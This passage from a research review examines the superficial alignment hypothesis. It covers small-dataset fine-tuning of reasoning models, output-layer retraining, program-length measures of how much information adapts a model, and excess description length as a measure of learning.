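| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6% | 33.4% |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3% | 29.3% |

LIMO did worst, although all 15 models had solved these problems in all eight undisturbed attempts. The average recovery rate was 74.9%. Models recovered least often when the solution was disturbed at the start, before they had restated the question. When Li and Goyal kept the model's opening paragraph, which usually restates the question, 13 of the models recovered more than 83.5% of the time, but LIMO and AM-Thinking stayed below 60%.

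Solutions rarely switch suddenly to another problem, so the test may be a poor measure of how LIMO handles its own mistakes. But the result is surprising because LIMO's training examples contained so much checking and revision. It suggests that LIMO learned to check steps within a coherent attempt but not to keep returning to the question.

The small dataset may not be the cause. AM-Thinking did almost as badly, although its developers trained it on 2.84 million examples and then used reinforcement learning. A model can also acquire the weakness from another model's solutions. When Li and Goyal fine-tuned small Qwen models on correct solutions by AM-Thinking, QwQ and Qwen3, the models trained on AM-Thinking's solutions recovered less often than the others, despite similar scores on ordinary problems. Reinforcement learning then raised their recovery rates by 15 to 29 points, which closed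 the gap.

To test the effect of dataset size, Li and Goyal trained Qwen2.5-3B base models on LIMO's 800 examples, on 600 other hard examples with long solutions, and on two sets of more than 8,000. The small sets did not always lead to worse recovery. But models saved at different points during training on them could have similar test scores and very different recovery rates, while the larger sets gave consistent results. The released LIMO model may therefore be an unusually fragile version, even though its benchmark scores gave no sign of this.

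### What ten examples can do

Yang and colleagues tested whether the gains come from a solution's form or its content by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on several altered versions of their ten examples. The averages below cover five mathematics tests.

| Ten training examples | Average | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 54.2% | 59.4% |
| Correct solutions | 64.0% | 81.2% | 84.2% |
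| Solutions with wrong answers | 62.6% | 79.2% | 88.2% |
| Steps out of order | 52.4% | 69.8% | 83.6% |
| Garbled characters | 51.6% | 64.4% | 80.1% |
| Mismatched solutions | 46.7% | 48.4% | 67.6% |
| Final answers only | 8.3% | 16.8% | 2.6% |

Ten examples can't have taught the model much mathematics, so it must already have had most of the ability. Choosing a different ten made little difference, with MATH500 scores having a standard deviation of only 0.6 points across five runs with different examples.

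Yang and colleagues conclude that the model learned to imitate a format and did not improve its reasoning. But their "format" is the whole step-by-step procedure, which includes much of what other researchers call reasoning. Early chain-of-thought experiments showed that a model is more likely to reach the right answer when it writes out its steps. The order of the steps also mattered. Wrong answers reduced the gain by only about 6%, while disrupting the steps reduced it by 44%.

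In the same study, adding more examples did not help. The student averaged 65.3% over four tests with ten examples from each source, and its average was never higher with larger sets, up to 2,500 from each. The cause may be the teacher more than the limits of fine-tuning. The teacher scored 83.2% on MATH500, and the student had already reached 81.2% with ten examples from each source, so it had little left to learn by imitation. The solutions were also short, so the plateau doesn't conflict with the finding that models keep improving with more long traces from stronger teachers.

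### When fine-tuning makes a model worse

Training the same model on final answers alone reduced its average to 8.3%, far below where it started. The examples were correct, but they all went straight to the answer, so training made the model less likely to begin a worked solution and taught it to skip the steps it needed.

Models that already write long chains of thought can get worse in the same way. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, on medical questions whose answers contained no reasoning. Its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%, and its average response shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273.

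They then used the same examples differently. They gave one copy of the model the question and the example answer, and asked it to respond in its own way, including its thinking. A second copy received only the question and wrote a response, and they trained it to predict each next token more as the first copy would. This method raised accuracy to 43.7% and kept most of the reasoning, with an average of 4,180 tokens. So the examples contained useful information that ordinary fine-tuning had failed to use.

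Shenfeld and colleagues found it difficult to use the method to make a model reason at length if it did not already do so, a limitation that matters for s1 and LIMO. Because the model learns from its own responses, the method preserves existing behavior better than it creates new behavior. Training on another model's traces can change behavior more, but it can also do more damage.

Imitating another model seems most likely to lower scores when its style is unfamiliar and the student has too little capacity or training to use it well. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 43.4% after training on short solutions but only 33.5% after training on long traces from one of DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight models. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, training on examples from DeepSeek-R1 gave worse results than training on examples from the much smaller Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, perhaps because ten examples are too few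 to learn R1's wordy style. Even the 32-billion-weight Qwen model got worse when Sun and colleagues trained it on only 100 R1 traces, though 200 were enough to improve it.

A failed fine-tuning run is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 16.8% of MATH500 after training on ten answers without working, and 81.2% after training on ten worked solutions. Prompting can also understate what a model can do. When Yang and colleagues put two worked examples in the prompt instead of training on them, the model's GSM8K score fell from 57.7% to 28.1%, though its OlympiadBench score rose from 16.6% to 29.8%.

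The same caution applies to LIMO's weak result on Qwen1.5 and to the small models that learned little from long traces. These models may lack the necessary knowledge or skill, but the traces may also have suited them badly, or the training may have been too short. Trying several teachers, trace lengths and learning rates would make a negative result more convincing. If a model's score falls after fine-tuning, researchers could train it briefly on its own earlier answers to unrelated questions. A quick recovery would suggest that fine-tuning had suppressed the ability without removing it.

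## Can the superficial alignment hypothesis be stated precisely enough to test?

Zhou and colleagues' wording of the superficial alignment hypothesis leaves three important words undefined. A model's "knowledge" might mean the facts it gives when asked, or any fact a suitable prompt could draw out. A "capability" might mean a score the model reaches by default, or one it could reach after a small change. "Format" might cover only headings and a friendly opening, or also working through a problem in steps.

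The same result can therefore support the hypothesis or refute it. For example, ten worked solutions greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's mathematics. The hypothesis predicts this improvement if working in steps counts as a format, but if a capability is whatever a model does by default, the solutions taught the model a new capability and the hypothesis is false. Researchers have since tried to replace terms such as "format" and "capability" with measurable quantities.

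### Retraining only the output layer

A language model's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, h. The output layer, a single matrix W, then turns h into a score for every possible next token:

scores = Wh

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, call knowledge superficial if a model can acquire it by changing W alone. The earlier layers, which relate the words of the text to one another, stay the same, so the model processes any given text exactly as before and only chooses its next word differently.

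The team compared Llama-2 base models with their official chat versions. They trained an addition to each base model's W to bring the base model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to the chat model's. They used the chat model's predictions as the target because training on outside answers might have taught the base model things that the chat model didn't know.

The table shows results on school mathematics (GSM8K), on questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and on harmful requests (AdvBench).

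| Llama-2 model | GSM8K: correct | TruthfulQA: true and informative | AdvBench: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7% | 34% | 66% |
| 7B fine-tuned on LIMA's examples | 5.8% | 42% | 84% |
| 7B with new output layer | 14.0% | 66% | 0% |
| 7B chat | 23.0% | 68% | 0% |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 23% | 80% |
| 13B fine-tuned on LIMA's examples | 11.4% | 51% | 82% |
| 13B with new output layer | 22.6% | 55% | 0% |
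| 13B chat | 32.4% | 71% | 0% |

The new output layer eliminated harmful answers as completely as the chat training had, but it recovered only 53% of the gain in mathematics for the smaller model and 62% for the larger one. Chen and colleagues conclude that much of what the chat models learned was superficial, especially for safety, but that reasoning requires something deeper.

One of their examples shows the difference. A customer buys 3 dozen donuts at $68, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55, all priced per dozen. The base model added the three prices and got $203. With the new output layer, it correctly worked out the three costs as $204, $160 and $330, but gave their sum as $894. The chat model gave the right total, $694. The model with the new output layer had learned to set out a solution in steps, but it still added incorrectly.

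Another experiment supports the view that the output layer mostly changes style. The team fitted a version of the change that uses a model's token scores instead of h, so they could move it between models. Adding the change from the 7B models to the 13B base model raised the larger model's GSM8K score from 6.6% to 16.8%. The smaller model probably didn't supply mathematics that the larger one lacked.

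The conclusion about reasoning is less secure. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), by Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, objects that there is no reason to restrict superficial knowledge to what a linear layer can read. The output layer can use only the values that earlier layers compute. A prompt or a small change to an earlier layer might lead a model to process three numbers differently and add them correctly. If no change to the output layer had the same effect, the ability would count as deep under this restriction, even if it was easy to bring out.

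The definition also doesn't account for how large a change is. Llama-2-7B's output layer has about 131 million numbers, one for each pairing of 32,000 tokens with the 4,096 numbers in h. Morris and colleagues improved a model's mathematics by training 13 numbers that altered its inner layers. If the concern is how much a change could have taught the model, an improvement from training 13 numbers in the inner layers is much better evidence of a latent ability than one from training 131 million in the output layer.

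These results also don't show much about fine-tuning on a thousand examples. Llama-2's chat versions were trained on tens of thousands of examples and more than a million human comparisons, so they may have learned some mathematics that the base models didn't know.

### Measuring an ability by the length of a program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues ask how much information someone would have to add to a model to get a given performance. They define a task T by its possible inputs, how likely each input is, and a rule for scoring the outputs. A program's score on the task is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a score d is then

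C(T at score d) = length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least d

For 90% on school mathematics, this is presumably very long, because the program must handle English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic. The second definition gives the program free access to a model's weights, θ:

C(T at score d, given θ) = length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least d using θ

The difference between the two lengths is the information the model contains about the task. If the second length is at most b bits, the model is *adaptable* to the task within b bits. The hypothesis is then that a pretrained model can reach a high score on many complex tasks of practical interest within a small number of bits.

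These definitions extend Kolmogorov complexity, a standard way to measure the information in a string of symbols by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Nobody can compute such lengths in general, but any program that reaches the score gives an upper bound. The team wrote its programs in Python and counted the script and any data it loads, but not the model or software libraries.

This lets them compare three ways of adapting a model on a single scale.

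| Method | What the program does | Length, apart from the script |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | Decodes the examples, fine-tunes the model on them, then answers questions | Size of the compressed examples |
| Adapter, such as a LoRA | Adds the trained numbers to the model, then answers questions | Usually 16 bits for each trained number |
| Prompt | Decodes the prompt, puts it before each question, then answers | Size of the compressed prompt |

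The program uses the model itself to compress text. Each token takes up space equal to its training loss in bits, so text to which the model assigns high probability takes very little space. When the text is a training set, the program decodes one batch, trains the model on it, and uses the updated model to decode the next, so later examples tend to take less space than earlier ones.

Adapters take up much more space. A rank-1 LoRA for a single 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 8,192 numbers, which take up 16 kilobytes, and a model has many such matrices.

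### How short were the programs?

The team tested SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, and the 7- and 32-billion-weight versions of Olmo3. For most experiments, they used each model as it was after the first stage of pretraining. Olmo's developers added reasoning traces later, during mid-training, so those traces can't explain the results.

With an empty prompt, the three models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. This program probably used a prompt, since most of the shortest programs in the study did. If so, the script took up 3,704 bits and the compressed prompt took up 654, or about 82 bytes, which is roughly one line of ordinary text.

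A program of 151 kilobytes raised the score to 78.4%, so 6 more points took a program about 280 times as long. On English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 22.6 to 34.4. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that can be checked automatically, all three models reached their best scores with programs of slightly more than 1.25 megabytes.

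On GSM8K with Olmo3-7B, prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, small training sets at medium lengths, and adapters at the longest. Fine-tuning on a small set is therefore not always the most compact way to bring out an ability, though it can achieve more than a prompt.

The 545-byte program is strong evidence that Olmo3-32B already had most of the arithmetic and reading ability it needed. Some of the gain may have come from showing the model what kind of answer to give, because a base model with an empty prompt may not try to solve the problem at all. But that part of the gain would also come from bringing out an ability the model already had.

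A short program is weaker evidence that a model already had an ability if the program trains the model. The definition doesn't count how long a program runs, so a short one could still teach the model a great deal. In the experiment by Wang, Yang and colleagues, reinforcement learning on a single problem doubled a Qwen model's MATH500 score after more than a million attempts at that problem. A program that did this would need to contain little more than the problem, its answer and a training script. We couldn't tell from its length alone whether the training drew out an existing ability or created a new one.

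The definition also doesn't count the work of finding the program. The team trained each adapter on a full dataset (395,000 examples for mathematics) but counted only the adapter. A short adapter shows that a compact change exists, but it doesn't show that a developer could have found that change with only a few examples.

### What happens to the length after further training?

Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the measurements on models with random weights, pretrained models, and models that developers had further trained as assistants. No program got Olmo3-7B above 1.1% on GSM8K when it started from random weights, but the best program reached 67.6% after pretraining. The same methods and training data were available in both cases, so the difference is direct evidence that the examples could not have taught the mathematics by themselves.

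The difference was smaller on IFEval, where the best scores were 26.6% from random weights and 68.5% after pretraining. Some of IFEval's conditions, such as avoiding commas, require hardly any understanding of the request.

The pretrained models needed fairly long programs to reach their best scores. Olmo3-7B needed about 625 kilobytes on GSM8K and 3.1 megabytes on IFEval. SmolLM3 needed about 6.2 gigabytes to reach 58.4% on GSM8K. That is roughly the size of all its weights, so the program could have contained a complete new model. SmolLM3's best score is therefore no evidence that the pretrained model already had the ability.

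After the developers' further training, using programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference to either model's scores. The team conclude that this training greatly reduces the information needed to reach strong performance. They call this a precise version of the idea that later training resurfaces what a model learned in pretraining.

But the later training also raised the best scores. SmolLM3 went from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. Its developers used about 150 gigabytes of text for this stage, including questions based on GSM8K's training set and instructions with the kinds of rules IFEval uses. The later training of both models included such data, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain the effect. The programs may have become shorter because the later training had already put the necessary information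 into the weights, which would happen whether it taught the model new skills or made old ones easier to use.

### The reply to critics, and what it costs

Raghavendra and colleagues took the hypothesis to predict that accuracy would level off after a few examples, but found that it kept rising. Nathan Lambert read the hypothesis in a similar way. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that how much information a model needs depends on the target score, and that some tasks may take a great deal to reach the highest scores. In their experiments, Olmo3-32B reached 72.2% with a 545-byte program, but even their longest programs did not score much above 78.4%.

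LIMA's success with 1,000 examples and the rising accuracy curves are compatible because they concern different levels of performance. This is a good answer to the claim that continued improvement refutes the hypothesis.

However, no single result can refute the new version. If a model reaches only 40% with a one-kilobyte program, a defender can allow a longer program or accept a lower score. The team found no principled cutoff, so they report the whole trade-off between program length and score and call their definition informal. The hypothesis is also only that *many* tasks behave this way, so a failure on any one of them would not refute it.

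Another difficulty is that finding a program gives only an upper bound on the length of the shortest one, because a shorter program may exist that nobody has found. The team tried to find shorter programs by combining a small training set with a few trained numbers that controlled the effect of each batch. This gave no improvement, and they could not tell whether their earlier programs were close to the shortest possible or the new method was poor.

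Even the evidence in favour is incomplete, because the hypothesis concerns tasks that are complex *without* the model, and the team could not measure that complexity. It is reasonable to assume that a few kilobytes of code could not solve school word problems without a language model, but the experiments did not show this.

Researchers could still test a narrower claim by choosing the numbers in advance. They might predict that a program of at most one kilobyte can get a certain base model to 70% on a newly written test. Finding such a program would confirm the prediction. If several good methods failed to find one, that would be substantial evidence against the prediction, though not proof.

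### How much does a model learn from its examples?

Program length shows how little information is enough to produce an ability. Donoway and colleagues instead measure how much useful information a model takes in during a particular training run. Their measure, excess description length, is

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL

where ℓᵢ is the loss on the response in example i just before the model first trains on it, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples of the same kind. The sum in brackets is the space needed to store the responses with the model's help, much as in the programs that contain a training set. The second term is the space that the finished model would still need for the same number of new responses.

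Suppose a model encodes four training responses in 10, 6, 4 and 4 bits, just before it is trained on each one, for a total of 24. If new responses take 3 bits each after training, four would take 12. The excess description length is the difference, 12 bits, or 3 per example. If the training answers were coin tosses, each would take one bit, and so would each new answer after training. The excess description length would then be zero, even if the model had memorised every toss.

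The paper predicts different curves for the information gained per example when fine-tuning brings out an ability and when it teaches one. If the model already has the ability, the first few examples provide most of the information, so the curve falls as the training set grows. If the ability is new, the curve may rise before it falls.

The case described earlier, in which one example is enough to identify the right rule from a list of 1,024, illustrates what it means to bring out an ability. If each rule predicts a different answer, the first answer takes 10 bits to encode and later ones take none, because they are predictable. The average is therefore 1 bit per example after 10 examples and 0.01 after 1,000.

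For teaching, Donoway and colleagues use the coupon collector's problem, in which someone draws coupons at random until they have one of every kind. Here the coupons are K separate concepts. The model answers questions about a concept well once it has seen one example of it, and until then each question costs D extra bits. After n examples, the share of concepts it has not seen is about e^(−n/K), which gives

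EDL ≈ KD(1 − e^(−n/K)) − nDe^(−n/K)

The first term is the number of extra bits needed the first time each concept appears. The second is the number of extra bits still needed on new questions because the model has not seen every concept. The table uses 1,000 concepts and 10 extra bits for each.

| Training examples | Concepts seen | EDL per example: 1,000 new concepts | EDL per example: choosing one rule |
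|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.1 bits |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.64 bits | 0.01 bits |
| 1,790 | 83% | 2.98 bits | 0.006 bits |
| 5,000 | 99% | 1.92 bits | 0.002 bits |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 1.00 bits | 0.001 bits |

With 100 examples, almost every example is new to the model, and together they require about 952 extra bits. Most new questions would be just as hard for the finished model to predict, and another hundred would require 905 extra bits. Only the difference, 47 bits, counts as learning that carries over. The information gained per example peaks at about 1.79 examples per concept, then falls because most further examples repeat earlier concepts.

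### Do real models follow these curves?

Donoway and colleagues report that Llama and Qwen models showed the predicted patterns on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. In the most useful test, they first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication, and then fine-tuned it on a task that required the skill. The curve changed from the teaching pattern to the other predicted pattern, and the information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is much better evidence than comparing tasks that seem familiar or unfamiliar, because the researchers controlled what the model had learned beforehand.

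*Bits That Count* (2026) tests the measure on a wider range of tasks, including reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. It finds that bringing out an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to produce much of a model's best performance.

The shape of the curve can still mislead. In the coupon example, the curve for a task with only 100 concepts would peak at about 179 examples. Researchers whose smallest training set had 500 examples would see only the falling part and might conclude that the model already had the ability. A new skill that consists of one simple rule might produce no rise at all. Learning the answer format can also make the curve fall at the start, so Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring the loss only on the answer.

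The measure also depends on the training method, because changing the learning rate changes the losses both during and at the end of training. This would complicate a test on long reasoning. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen on DeepSeek-R1's traces, Qwen's AIME24 score fell with 100 examples, then rose quickly with 200 and 500. That looks like the teaching pattern, but the smaller sets also gave the model fewer updates, which could have produced the same pattern even if the ability was latent.

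Fine-tuning on small sets poses a further difficulty, because the loss on new text can rise while performance improves, as it did for LIMA and in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments with repeated traces. In Donoway and colleagues' framework, a higher final loss means a lower excess description length, and a negative value means that training has made the model's predictions worse overall. A model could therefore have a negative value even though it had become a better assistant or solved more problems. Scoring only the final answers would help in mathematics, but most of LIMA's prompts have no single correct answer.
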